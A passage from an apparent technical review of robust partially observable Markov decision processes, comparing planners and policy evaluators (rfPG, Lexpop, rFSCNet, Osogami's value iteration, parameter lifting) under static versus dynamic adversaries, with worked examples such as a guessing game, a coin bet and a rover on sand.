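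Across six benchmarks, covering the whole list of environments helped mainly when the list was long. On the three longest lists, with roughly 6,000, 12,000 and 131,000 environments, controllers trained by rfPG on ten environments reached 83, 84 and 91 per cent of the value that rfPG achieved with the full list, while the best rival reached 80, 81 and 64 per cent. On the three shorter lists, rfPG did almost as well with ten environments as with the full list, and in a network-scheduling problem with 140 environments some rivals did slightly better than rfPG.

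The researchers also replaced the worst environment in each round with a random one. This made little difference in the network problem, where a random draw has a fair chance of finding a useful environment. In the problem of managing power in an electronic component, which has 131,000 environments, random selection gave much worse and more erratic results.

### Controllers taken from neural networks

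The gradient in rfPG involves every combination of state and memory node, which makes rfPG slow on models with many states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a recurrent neural network, which has its own memory, on simulated runs. Computing the exact value of such a network's policy is usually impossible, so the paper's program, Lexpop, builds a finite-state controller that imitates the policy. PAYNT then finds the environment where this controller performs worst. Lexpop adds that environment to a collection, continues training the network on the whole collection, and extracts a new controller.

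Lexpop has two ways to extract a controller. One merges histories after which the network behaves in statistically similar ways. The other trains a second network to copy the original with a limited number of memory nodes, which lets the user set the controller's size. The table compares the second with rfPG. Each method had an hour per run, and the values are averages of the middle half of ten runs. Higher is better within each row.

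| Problem | States | Environments | rfPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Fixed obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205.1 | −218.3 |
| Network scheduling | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Patrolling adversaries | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.2 | −163.2 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Patrolling adversaries, large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.4 | −170.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.8 | −86.9 |

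rfPG does better on the two smallest models and far worse on the drone and moving-obstacle problems. In those two, Hudák and colleagues had to limit rfPG to a single memory node, because it couldn't otherwise finish its first round of computation. A controller with one node can't accumulate evidence about which environment it is in. Some of Lexpop's advantage may therefore come from having memory at all, and not from the neural network as such.

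Extracting a controller from the network also reduces performance. In the large problem with patrolling adversaries, the gap between the network's simulated performance and the controller's exact worst-case value widened as the network improved. The two figures cover different environments, since the simulations used only the collection and the exact value covers the full list. To isolate the effect of extraction, Hudák and colleagues trained a copy of the network without the limit on memory and tested it on the collection. It performed as well as the original, so they attribute the gap to the small number of memory nodes.

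## Planning against each adversary

AB-HSVI, rfPG and Lexpop plan against a static adversary, but they need a finite list of environments. If a probability can take any value in an interval, the list is infinite. Many planners then use dynamic programming, which finds the best last decision for each history, then works backward to the first. At each decision, the planner assumes the worst probabilities for that point, so on a static problem this method tends to solve the dynamic one instead.

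### How recalculating changes a plan

In the guessing game, the best policy against a static adversary guesses $a$ with probability ¾ after signal 1 and always guesses $b$ after signal 2, which guarantees 0.625. Suppose the agent adopts this policy, sees signal 1 and works out the worst case again. Under the original policy, its chance of winning could now be as low as ¼, at $p = 0$. Guessing by a fair coin flip wins with probability ½ for every $p$, so the agent switches to that. After signal 2 it would still guess $b$, which guarantees ½, because no other guess guarantees more. Recalculating raises the guarantee after signal 1 and doesn't change the one after signal 2, but it lowers the guarantee for the whole game from 0.625 to 0.5.

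To see how this can happen, let $f_1(p)$ and $f_2(p)$ be the agent's chances of winning after the two signals. A static adversary chooses one $p$ for both, while an agent that recalculates uses the worst $p$ for each:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min_p f_1(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min_p f_2(p) \;\le\; \min_p \left[\tfrac{1}{2} f_1(p) + \tfrac{1}{2} f_2(p)\right]$$

For the original plan, the left side is 0.375 and the right side is 0.625. The left side uses $p = 0$ after signal 1 and $p = 1$ after signal 2, a combination only a dynamic adversary can choose. An agent that maximises the left side gets the dynamic robust value, 0.5.

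Recalculating can also make an agent ignore what it has learned. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is fixed at either 0.1 or 0.9. An agent that plans ahead guesses that the second toss will match the first, and is right with probability 0.82. An agent that recalculates the worst case after the first toss still treats both coins as possible, so it guesses at random, and would do the same after a hundred heads in a row. It could rule out any coin that makes the results too unlikely, but its guarantee would fail if it ruled out the true one.

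### Rectangular sets of priors

Economists have studied the same problem in people who cannot put a single probability on an event. In the multiple-priors model, a person has a set of probability distributions, called priors, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) extended this model to decisions over time. Their central axiom, dynamic consistency, requires a plan that is best at the start to still be best when the time comes to carry it out. They derive from this axiom a utility that can be computed backwards one step at a time, the updating of each prior separately by Bayes' rule, and a condition on the set of priors called rectangularity.

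A set of priors is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the first event from one prior with the probabilities of what follows each result from any others always gives a prior in the set. In the guessing game, each $p$ gives one prior over signals and outcomes. Combining $p = 0$ after signal 1 with $p = 1$ after signal 2 gives a distribution that no single $p$ produces, so the set of priors is not rectangular, even though the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular.

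Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, note that under the worst-case criterion, rectangularity is necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency. They also describe how to repair a group of experts' set of priors when it is not rectangular, by adding imaginary experts until it becomes the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. In the guessing game, the repaired set contains every pair of values for $p$, one for each signal. These are the dynamic adversary's options, so a planner that uses dynamic programming on the static game makes the same repair, even if its designer didn't intend it.

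The conflict also arises in the smooth ambiguity model, which, unlike the worst-case criterion, takes all the priors into account and penalises options whose expected utility varies a lot between them. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that under this model a person can stick to plans while ignoring events that can no longer happen only if a condition much like rectangularity holds. A person with a single prior avoids the conflict because a set with one member is always rectangular.

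### Whether to commit

If $p$ is fixed before the signal, the committed agent wins with probability 0.625 whatever $p$ is. The agent that recalculates wins with probability $¾ - p/4$, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.75, so it does better than the committed agent only when $p$ is below ½. Commitment raises the guaranteed probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.625. An operator who must certify a policy before it runs has good reason to prefer the higher guarantee. Commitment is also easier for a program than for a person, since the program can store the policy and never recalculate.

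The argument for replanning is that the hedge depends on a reward the agent can no longer get. Suppose that a correct guess after signal 2 pays $\lambda$ instead of 1, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 2. The best committed policy then guesses $a$ after signal 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}$$

If $\lambda = 0$ the agent tosses a fair coin, and if $\lambda = 2$ it always guesses $a$. But once signal 1 has appeared, the agent will never receive $\lambda$, so it seems odd that its value should affect the guess. Consequentialism is the principle that only what can still happen should matter, and a committed agent violates it.

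An agent can also keep to its plan by adjusting its beliefs. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* gives algorithms for this, but the updated beliefs must depend on the payoffs available in the problem, on the original plan, or on both. In the guessing game, the agent could discard every $p$ except ½ after signal 1. Both guesses would then look equally good, and it would have no reason to abandon the ¾. But the agent would be discarding the other values only to preserve its plan, since the signal is no evidence for $p = ½$.

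Which argument the operator should follow depends mostly on how sure they are that $p$ cannot vary with the signal. If a physical cause fixes $p$, recalculating protects the agent against variation that cannot happen. If the operator has merely assumed that $p$ is fixed, the fair coin is safer, because its guarantee of 0.5 holds against either adversary.

Dynamic programming can still help with a static problem if nature first commits to a prior over the environments, as in the method of Bovy, Probine and colleagues. In the guessing game, the worst prior puts all its weight on $p = ½$. Against that prior, the fair coin and the ¾ plan do equally well, but only the ¾ plan guarantees 0.625. The planner must therefore also find the right mixture of best responses.

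### Value iteration over beliefs

The first general planning method for robust POMDPs solves the dynamic problem directly. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, extended value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, to beliefs with uncertain probabilities. Let $p(s',z \mid s)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ and observing $z$, let $\mathcal{P}^a$ be the set from which nature picks these probabilities after action $a$, and let $b'$ be the updated belief. The value at step $n$ is

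$$V_n(b) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}^a} \left\{ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s,s',z} b(s)\, p(s',z \mid s)\, V_{n+1}(b') \right\}$$

The minimum is inside the maximum, so nature sees the action before it chooses. The equation also takes a separate minimum for each belief and step, which makes nature a dynamic adversary. In the guessing game, the equation gives 0.5.

Osogami proves that if the uncertainty sets are convex, the value is a convex function of the belief, and that with discounting the values converge as the horizon grows. An ordinary POMDP with a finite horizon needs only finitely many alpha-vectors, but the robust version can need infinitely many. The practical algorithm keeps one alpha-vector for each of a limited number of beliefs, which gives a lower bound on the true value. If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, each update is a linear program. The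 algorithm found a robust policy in 24 seconds on a small test problem in which an agent can detour to read an unreliable sign before choosing between heaven and hell.

To follow its policy, the agent has to update its belief without knowing the true probabilities. Osogami has it apply Bayes' rule with the probabilities that attain the minimum in the equation. This can fail badly in the guessing game. After signal 1 the minimum is at $p = ½$, so the agent believes that X and Y are equally likely. After signal 2 the minimum is at $p = 1$, so it believes that X and Y' are equally likely. Both guesses look equally good each time, so the agent can't tell from its belief that it should toss a coin after signal 1 and guess $b$ after signal 2. If it breaks ties by guessing $a$, nature can set $p = 0$, and the agent always loses.

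The value of 0.5 is still correct, because some policy attains it. Osogami's proof lets the agent mix alpha-vectors at random, and the coin toss after signal 1 is one such mixture. But a program that stores only the belief and picks the action that looks best may not achieve the value it computed.

Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021) also use value iteration, but they give the agent more information. In their model, according to Bovy and colleagues, the agent can observe nature's earlier choices, so it can apply Bayes' rule with the right probabilities. In the guessing game, an agent that learned $p$ before guessing could pick the more likely outcome. Its guarantee against a dynamic adversary would still be 0.5, but it would no longer need to randomize.

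Saghafian's 2018 method applies a dynamic solution to a static problem. Bovy and colleagues report that the problem statement has one fixed but unknown model, while the algorithm lets nature choose again at every step after seeing the agent's action. An algorithm of this kind would return 0.5 for the guessing game, although the answer to the stated problem is 0.625. If nature is purely hostile, the lower figure is still a valid guarantee. Saghafian's nature is not purely hostile, so this argument does not automatically apply to his criterion.

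### Optimising a controller

Value iteration over beliefs becomes slow when there are many states. Other methods search for a good but not necessarily optimal finite-state controller, whose memory nodes take the place of the belief. In 2020, Suilen, Jansen and two colleagues turned the search for a memoryless policy into a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) made the optimisation problems exponentially smaller, which made it possible to handle larger models and add memory. It uses sequential convex programming, which solves a series of convex approximations, each based on the previous solution. The user must choose the number of memory nodes and the structure of the memory in advance, and the search may stop at a local optimum that is far from the best controller.

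Bovy and colleagues classify both methods as static. The label may make little practical difference for the 2020 method, because its policies are memoryless. It matters more for the 2021 method, whose controllers can have memory.

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024; presented at ECAI in 2025) describes an algorithm that uses a static adversary in one part and a dynamic adversary in another. The algorithm learns the structure of the memory from data. It starts with any POMDP in the uncertainty set and repeats five steps.

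1. Compute an approximately optimal policy for the current POMDP.
2. Simulate that policy and train a recurrent neural network to imitate it.
3. Group similar memory states of the network to obtain a finite-state controller.
4. Compute the controller's worst-case value, and save the controller if it is the best so far.
5. Choose a new POMDP that is bad for this controller, and return to step 1.

In step 4, nature may choose different probabilities for each combination of state and memory node. This is the dynamic adversary, and it gives a valid bound that may be lower than the static value. In step 5, nature must choose one distribution for each state-action pair and keep it. A linear program makes the choice, using the values from step 4. In terms of rewards, and with $\delta(a \mid n, s)$ as the probability that the controller takes action $a$ in memory node $n$, it picks the distribution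 that attains

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{n} \sum_{s'} \delta(a \mid n, s)\, p(s')\, V(s',n')$$

where $n'$ is the next memory node.

Galesloot and colleagues call this choice a heuristic. The sum gives every memory node equal weight, however rarely the agent is in it, and this can produce the wrong answer in the guessing game. For example, a controller with one node for each signal might guess $a$ with probability 0.9 after signal 1 and always guess $b$ after signal 2. Its expected reward is $0.55 + 0.15p$, so the worst static choice is $p = 0$. The linear program instead minimises $(0.1 + 0.8p) + (1 - p)$, which gives $p = 1$, the best case for the agent. The error arises because the sum does not account for the agent reaching $s$ only half as often after signal 2 as after signal 1. Such an error can misdirect the training, but it cannot make the reported guarantee false, because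 the guarantee comes from step 4.

The dynamic evaluation also affects which controller the algorithm saves. It scores the ¾ plan at 0.375 and the fair coin at 0.5, so the algorithm would save the fair coin, although the ¾ plan is better against a static adversary. The researchers state conditions under which the loop would converge to a local optimum, but they cannot prove that retraining the network improves the controller each time.

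The program, rFSCNet, was tested on a problem in which an aircraft must avoid a collision and on three grid games with opponents. The table gives the worst-case expected cost in two of these problems, so lower is better. The first row is for an agent that sees the full state, and no controller in the other rows can do better.

| Method | Aircraft | Evade |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation | 94.24 | 31.19 |
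| Sequential convex programming, 3 nodes | 116.03 | 37.97 |
| Sequential convex programming, 9 nodes | 116.58 | 39.78 |
| rFSCNet, up to 9 nodes, median of 20 runs | 103.30 | 37.61 |
| rFSCNet, up to 9 nodes, best of 20 runs | 102.03 | 36.65 |

In the aircraft problem, the median rFSCNet controller has a cost about 9 above the full-observation bound, compared with 22 for the best convex-programming controller. In Evade, the two methods perform almost equally well. rFSCNet also does best in a third problem, Avoid, but in the fourth, Intercept, convex programming with three nodes does best. Intercept requires the agent to gather information, and rFSCNet imitates approximate policies that do this poorly, because the simpler of the two approximations assumes that the agent will see the full state after one step.

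Choosing bad models for training didn't always help. In Evade, networks trained without this step sometimes did better, and in Avoid, a network trained only on the upper ends of the intervals did slightly better than rFSCNet. But a network trained only on the lower ends failed badly in Avoid, and a user would not know in advance which ends to choose.

The convex-programming controllers performed worse with more memory. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the larger optimisation problem has more poor solutions where the method can get stuck. The scoring may also contribute, because they define a controller's worst-case value against a dynamic adversary, which can respond to the extra memory nodes. A method designed for a static adversary does not account for those responses.

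### Which method assumes which adversary

Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods by stickiness and order of play. One of these, by El Chamie and Mostafa (2018), makes an existing policy more robust to imprecise sensors. The last three rows of the table use the later papers' own definitions. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that are not sums of rewards.

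| Method | Stickiness | Order of play |
|---|---|---|
| Osogami | Zero (dynamic) | Agent first |
| El Chamie and Mostafa | Zero (dynamic) | Agent first |
| Saghafian, algorithm (the problem statement is static, nature first) | Zero (dynamic) | Agent first |
| Nakao, Jiang and Shen | Zero (dynamic) | Agent first |
| Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020 | Full (static) | Nature first |
| Cubuktepe and colleagues | Full (static) | Nature first |
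| Galesloot and colleagues, evaluation | Zero (dynamic) | Makes no difference |
| Galesloot and colleagues, choice of next model | Full (static) | Nature first |
| Latha and colleagues | Zero (dynamic) | Agent first |

In the first six rows, every dynamic adversary sees the agent's action and no static one does. Bovy and colleagues consider these the most intuitive pairings. These rows leave out a wind that changes from minute to minute but doesn't depend on the drone's latest turn, which would be a dynamic adversary with nature moving first. The order of moves makes no difference for a dynamic adversary with an (s,a)-rectangular set, but if the set links the actions, a method from the first six rows would give the drone too low a guarantee.

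### Goals without rewards

An operator may care less about total reward than about whether the drone ever enters a no-fly zone or keeps returning to its charger forever. Such conditions on an endless run are called ω-regular objectives. Latha and colleagues proved in August 2026 that robust POMDPs with these objectives are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, meaning that a fast procedure converts either problem into the other. They assume a dynamic adversary that sees the agent's action, and (s,a)-rectangular sets with finitely many corners, such as intervals.

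A robust POMDP can be converted into a game by letting nature choose only among the corners of each uncertainty set. This restriction doesn't weaken nature, because it can reach any other point in the set by choosing a corner at random at every step. As with the two biased coins, this works only for a dynamic adversary, since a static one would have to keep the corner it drew.

Converting a game into a robust POMDP is harder, because the opponent in a game may receive an observation between the agent's move and its own, while nature in a robust POMDP responds to the agent's action immediately. Latha and colleagues solve this by adding a state before each of the opponent's moves. In this state, the agent has only one useful action and nature receives the observation.

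Because of the equivalence, known results about how hard such games are to solve also apply here. The table shows the results for an agent that has to reach a goal. "EXPTIME-complete" means that any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, and "undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly.

| Can the agent reach the goal... | Both see the state | Only nature sees the state | Neither fully sees the state |
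|---|---|---|---|
| in every possible run? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability 1? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| with probability as close to 1 as it likes? | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| with at least a given probability? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Some of this difficulty remains even when the model is known. Galesloot and colleagues note that finding the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, so they limit themselves to finite-state controllers.

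The answers can be different for a static adversary. For example, the agent can win the guessing game with probability at least 0.6 against a static adversary but not against a dynamic one. The answer to the question in the first row is the same for both adversaries if nature can change how likely each transition is but cannot make any transition impossible, because a policy then has the same possible runs against both.

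## Measuring the worst case of a given policy

A planner looks for the best policy, while a tester receives a finished one, such as a trained network or a set of hand-written rules. The tester's question is how low nature can push the reward of that particular policy $\pi$:

$$\inf_{\theta \in \Theta} V^{\pi,\theta}$$

When the policy $\pi$ is fixed, the tester doesn't have to search for good actions, but also loses the main reason to ignore the choice between a static and a dynamic adversary. The static and dynamic robust values are equal for (s,a)-rectangular sets when the agent sees the state and rewards are discounted, but these are values of the best policy, which may not be $\pi$.

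### Policies that ignore what they see

Suppose the agent in the guessing game can see whether it is in X, Y or Y'. It could then always guess right, so the robust value is 1 against either adversary. But if the developer delivers the ¾ plan, which doesn't depend on the state, the agent still scores 0.625 against a static adversary and 0.375 against a dynamic one.

Iyengar's lemma doesn't cover this policy, because the policy's guess in X depends on a signal it remembers. Any program with memory may behave like this, even if it fully observes the state. The alternating agent studied by Wang and colleagues also saw every state, but did far worse when nature could choose again.

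A policy's worst-case score against a static adversary can exceed its worst-case score against a dynamic one by almost the whole range of rewards. Suppose a lamp shows a number from 1 to 10 uniformly at random. Nature then puts a hazard behind one of ten doors, and the agent opens a door without knowing where the hazard is. The given policy opens the door whose number the lamp showed. A static adversary must fix the probability of placing the hazard behind each door before the lamp lights up, so the agent avoids the hazard with probability 0.9 whatever probabilities it chooses. A dynamic adversary sees the lamp and puts the hazard behind that door every time, so the policy scores 0.

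An agent that drew its own secret number would score 0.9 against both adversaries, and no policy can guarantee more. The two robust values are therefore equal, even though the agent can't see the hazard. The choice of adversary still matters when testing a given policy, because the worst-case score of the policy with the lamp differs by 0.9 between the two.

If the robust values differ, every policy that is optimal against the static adversary has a gap at least as large. Its static worst case is $V^*_{\text{stat}}$ by definition, and its dynamic worst case can't be above $V^*_{\text{dyn}}$, so

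$$\inf_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{stat}}} V^{\pi,\theta} - \inf_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{dyn}}} V^{\pi,\theta} \;\ge\; V^*_{\text{stat}} - V^*_{\text{dyn}}$$

In Bovy and colleagues' counterexample, the robust values differ by less than 1.2 points, but the static-optimal policy loses 4 points when the adversary becomes dynamic.

### Nature's best reply to a controller

The calculation is easiest for a finite-state controller. Let $\alpha(n)$ be the action the controller takes in memory node $n$, and let $n_z$ be the node it moves to after observation $z$. If all the probabilities are known, the state and node together form a Markov chain, a process with no decisions, and the policy has a single value. If the probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set, the only remaining choices are nature's.

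A dynamic adversary's best reply comes from a decision process over the pairs $(s,n)$. Its equation is the earlier one for an agent with memory, with the node as the memory and the observations written out:

$$V(s,n) = R(s,\alpha(n)) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,\alpha(n))} \sum_{s'} p(s') \sum_{z} O(z \mid s', \alpha(n))\, V(s', n_z)$$

Kraske and colleagues proved, for uncertain observations, that nature needs to track only this pair. With one step left, nature faces the same problem after every history that ends in the same pair, so it can make the same choice. The same holds one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Their proof extends this argument to discounted rewards without a time limit.

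If the set consists of intervals, the minimisation at each pair is simple. Nature gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns what remains in order of increasing value, filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next. Suppose three next states are worth 2, 5 and 9, and each must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Nature gives 0.6 to the one worth 2 and 0.2 to each of the others, for an average of 4.

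Suppose, for example, that a controller watches a coin land once and then bets that the next toss will land the other way. Nature may set the probability of heads anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and the bet doesn't affect the coin. A dynamic adversary works backwards through the controller's three nodes.

| Memory node | Bet | Nature's choice for heads | Agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen heads | Tails | 0.8 | 0.2 |
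| Has seen tails | Heads | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Start | None yet | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11 |

On the first toss, nature favours tails because it can more easily make the agent's bet lose after tails. The dynamic worst-case value is 0.11. Galesloot and colleagues use this kind of evaluation to score the controllers rFSCNet produces.

The calculation assumes that nature knows which node the controller is in. Nature can work this out if the controller is deterministic and nature sees all the controller's observations. Otherwise the calculation gives nature information it doesn't have, and the result may be lower than the true worst case. For example, suppose nature can't see the signal in the guessing game. The true worst case of the ¾ plan is then 0.625, even if nature may choose again, but the calculation over pairs still gives 0.375.

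### One assignment for every visit

A static adversary must use the same coin for both tosses. If heads has probability $p$, the agent wins when the two tosses differ, with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.18 at $p = 0.1$, rises to 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, and falls to 0.32 at $p = 0.8$, so the static worst-case value is 0.18. The minimisation is non-convex because the curve has a local minimum at each end of the interval. A descent method that starts at $p = 0.6$ stops at $p = 0.8$ and returns 0.32. Checking only the two ends would give the right answer here, but not in the earlier three-reward process, where the worst choice was in the middle of the interval.

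The tester should note the direction of this error. Every fixed $p$ that a search tries gives the policy at least its static worst-case value, so a search that stops too early reports a guarantee that is too high. The dynamic value, on the other hand, can't be above the static one. The two calculations together give a range:

$$0.11 \;\le\; \text{static worst case} \;\le\; 0.32$$

Parameter lifting, a technique from formal methods, narrows such a range by solving a dynamic problem on smaller and smaller intervals. Within each interval, the method lets the probability differ between visits, which gives a lower bound. If the bound is above a value that some fixed $p$ has already reached, the worst case can't be in that interval, so the method discards it. Otherwise it splits the interval and repeats the test on each part. A dynamic adversary can gain less by varying $p$ within a shorter interval.

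In the coin example, a trial at $p = 0.1$ gives 0.18. Splitting the original interval in half gives lower bounds of 0.145 for [0.1, 0.45] and 0.25 for [0.45, 0.8]. The second bound is above 0.18, so the program can discard the upper half. It can discard the upper half again after each of the next two splits.

| Interval that remains | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 to 0.45 | 0.145 |
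| 0.1 to 0.275 | 0.1625 |
| 0.1 to 0.1875 | 0.171 |

Each split halves the distance to 0.18. This is quick with one unknown probability, but with ten, halving each interval once produces 1,024 boxes. The program can often discard many of them, though no known method avoids exponential growth on every problem. Kraske and colleagues point out that the underlying decision problem is NP-hard.

### Equivalent MDPs, solvability and upper bounds

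*On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025) studies policy evaluation as a separate problem. Evaluating an agent's policy requires finding the nature policy that hurts it most, which the paper does by solving an equivalent MDP. The process over states and memory nodes is a small example of such an MDP. It describes a dynamic adversary because its states don't record the probabilities that nature has fixed.

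Krale and colleagues also ask whether the usual test problems can tell a good planner from a poor one. In some robust POMDPs, a planner can find an optimal policy while considering only a subset of nature's policies. They call such a problem solvable for that subset. The static guessing game, for instance, is solvable for just two nature policies, $p$ always 0 and $p$ always 1. The agent's chances of winning against these are

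$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-g_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-g_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}g_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are its probabilities of guessing $a$ after the two signals. The lower of the two chances is highest at $g_1 = ¾$ and $g_2 = 0$, which is the policy that is best against every $p$. The dynamic game is not solvable for the same pair. A planner that considered only those two policies would again choose the ¾ plan, which then guarantees 0.375 when 0.5 is possible.

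If a benchmark can be solved by considering only a very simple set of nature policies, it can't show whether a planner handles harder ones. Avoid, one of the grid games used to test rFSCNet, may be close to such a benchmark, since training only on the upper ends of the intervals worked well there. Krale and colleagues built three benchmarks that can be solved only by considering expressive sets of nature policies. Their experiments confirmed that assuming a naive nature doesn't solve these benchmarks, and showed that their evaluation method is accurate.

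A low worst-case score may mean that the policy is weak or that the problem is hard. To tell which, a tester needs an upper bound on the score any policy could guarantee. A better policy can improve the score by at most the gap between the current score and that bound. Krale and colleagues adapt two well-known upper bounds from ordinary POMDPs to robust ones and report that the adapted bounds are solid baselines.

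Such bounds usually come from giving the agent more information than it has. Poupart (2013) describes two of them in lecture slides on ordinary POMDPs. The QMDP bound assumes that the agent will see the state before its next action. This is often far too generous, so the fast informed bound assumes that the agent learns only the previous state and still has just an observation of the current one.

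The same two ideas give upper bounds of 1 and 0.625 for the dynamic guessing game. The first is 1 because an agent that sees X, Y or Y' always wins. The second is 0.625 because an agent that knows only whether it came from $s$ or $s'$ wins half the time after $s$, which occurs in three runs out of four, and always after $s'$. The fair-coin policy attains the true robust value of 0.5, so it can't be improved, but a tester who had only one of these bounds would have to allow for a possible improvement of 0.5 with the first or 0.125 with the second.

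The bound and the score must also refer to the same adversary. In the guessing game, the dynamic robust value of 0.5 is a valid upper bound on scores in a dynamic test, but not in a static test, where the ¾ plan scores 0.625.

### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

All these calculations start from a given uncertainty set, but often nobody knows how wide it should be. An engineer may know that a camera's calibration will drift but not by how much. Kraske and colleagues therefore compute the largest error that a policy tolerates. One of their examples is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose designers relied on an approximate model of its sensor readings.

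Let $Z_0$ be the assumed table of observation probabilities and $\Delta$ the largest acceptable loss. The tolerated deviation is

$$\delta^* = \max\left\{ \delta : V^{\pi}_{Z_0} - V^{\pi}_{Z} \le \Delta \ \text{ for all } Z \in \mathcal{B}(Z_0,\delta) \right\}$$

where $\mathcal{B}(Z_0,\delta)$ contains every table in which no probability differs from its assumed value by more than $\delta$. Observations that were impossible must remain impossible, so the answer doesn't cover a sensor that begins to produce readings the designer never expected. The tolerance is never larger in the non-sticky (dynamic) variant than in the sticky (static) one, because nature has more options at every $\delta$.

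A larger $\delta$ can only help nature, so a policy that fails at some $\delta$ also fails at every larger one. Robust Interval Search can therefore use binary search. It tests the midpoint of the range, keeps the upper half if the policy passes or the lower half if it fails, and repeats. About 24 tests locate $\delta^*$ to within $10^{-7}$.

Each test is a worst-case evaluation. In the non-sticky variant, the algorithm splits every time step into a move, whose probabilities are known, and an observation, whose probabilities lie in intervals. This split ensures that nature's choices correspond to a valid table. Putting the intervals on the combined probability of a move and an observation would be simpler but wouldn't ensure this. The sticky variant uses parameter lifting.

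If every evaluation is exact, the algorithm returns a deviation within the search tolerance of $\delta^*$, and the policy's loss at that deviation is within the limit. The non-sticky variant runs in polynomial time, and the sticky variant takes time at most exponential in the number of unknown probabilities. The programs that Kraske and colleagues ran use approximate evaluations, so the loss can exceed the limit by at most the evaluation precision, which they set to $10^{-7}$. They have no proof of how close the deviation returned by these programs is to $\delta^*$.

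The difference is obvious in Tiger, a standard problem in which the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. The table shows how much deviation policies for three to seven steps tolerate for a 10 per cent loss.

| Steps | Relevant unknowns (sticky) | Tolerance, non-sticky | Time | Tolerance, sticky | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.0056 | 0.002 s | 0.0056 | 1.2 s |
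| 4 | 6 | 0.0052 | 0.005 s | 0.0052 | 14 s |
| 5 | 8 | 0.0093 | 0.006 s | 0.0093 | 277 s |
| 6 | 10 | 0.0061 | 0.013 s | – | Out of memory |
| 7 | 12 | 0.0090 | 0.015 s | – | Out of memory |

The sticky times leave out some of the program's overhead, so the real difference is larger. The non-sticky program also handled a version of RockSample with a chain of about 1.5 million states in roughly half an hour.

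Where both programs finished, they gave the same tolerance to four decimal places. Another experiment suggests that such agreement is common in standard problems. Kraske and colleagues computed the non-sticky tolerance for five sizes of loss in each of three problems, then drew at least 100,000 random static tables at the edges of the allowed range. In all fifteen cases, the worst static table caused as much loss as the dynamic adversary, to the precision they report. A static adversary can't do more harm than a dynamic one, so the two must be equally harmful in these cases. This is probably because a wrong reading hurts these policies whatever is in their memory, so the same errors do the most harm at every node.

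Random search did worse at finding the dynamic adversary. In a problem about when to feed a baby, the largest loss caused by any of 200,000 random dynamic adversaries was 4.91 per cent, while the true worst case was 5 per cent. A dynamic adversary has many more probabilities to set, so a random draw rarely gets all of them right.

The two variants come apart in a small problem with a rover. A short corridor contains one of four kinds of sand. The rover can cross large smooth grains and small angular ones but gets stuck in the other two kinds. It measures the size, then the texture, and enters the corridor if the two readings describe sand it can cross. Otherwise it takes a longer route, which costs 0.1 of the reward of 1. The published values fit a model in which the four kinds are equally likely and each reading is normally right 99 per cent of the time. If $e$ is the probability that the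 rover misjudges the corridor, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.1e) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9(1-e) = 0.95 - \tfrac{e}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, nature can raise the chance of a wrong reading to 0.11. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so that the rover should stay out. If it has read the size correctly, nature wants it to misread the texture. But if it has already mistaken the grains for small ones, a correct reading of the texture sends it into the sand, and nature wants the sensor to work. A static adversary must use the same error rate in both situations, while a dynamic one can reduce the error rate to 0.01 after a wrong size reading:

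$$e_{\text{stat}} = 0.89 \times 0.11 + 0.11 \times 0.89 = 0.1958$$

$$e_{\text{dyn}} = 0.89 \times 0.11 + 0.11 \times 0.99 = 0.2068$$

| Adversary | Worst-case value at $\delta = 0.1$ | Tolerated deviation for a 10 per cent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Static (sticky) | 0.8521 | 0.1078 |
| Dynamic (non-sticky) | 0.8466 | 0.1006 |

The gap is small because the rover misreads the size in only 11 per cent of runs, and the extra freedom does not help nature in the rest. In the guessing game, nature did best with opposite probabilities after two equally common signals, and the ¾ plan lost 0.25.

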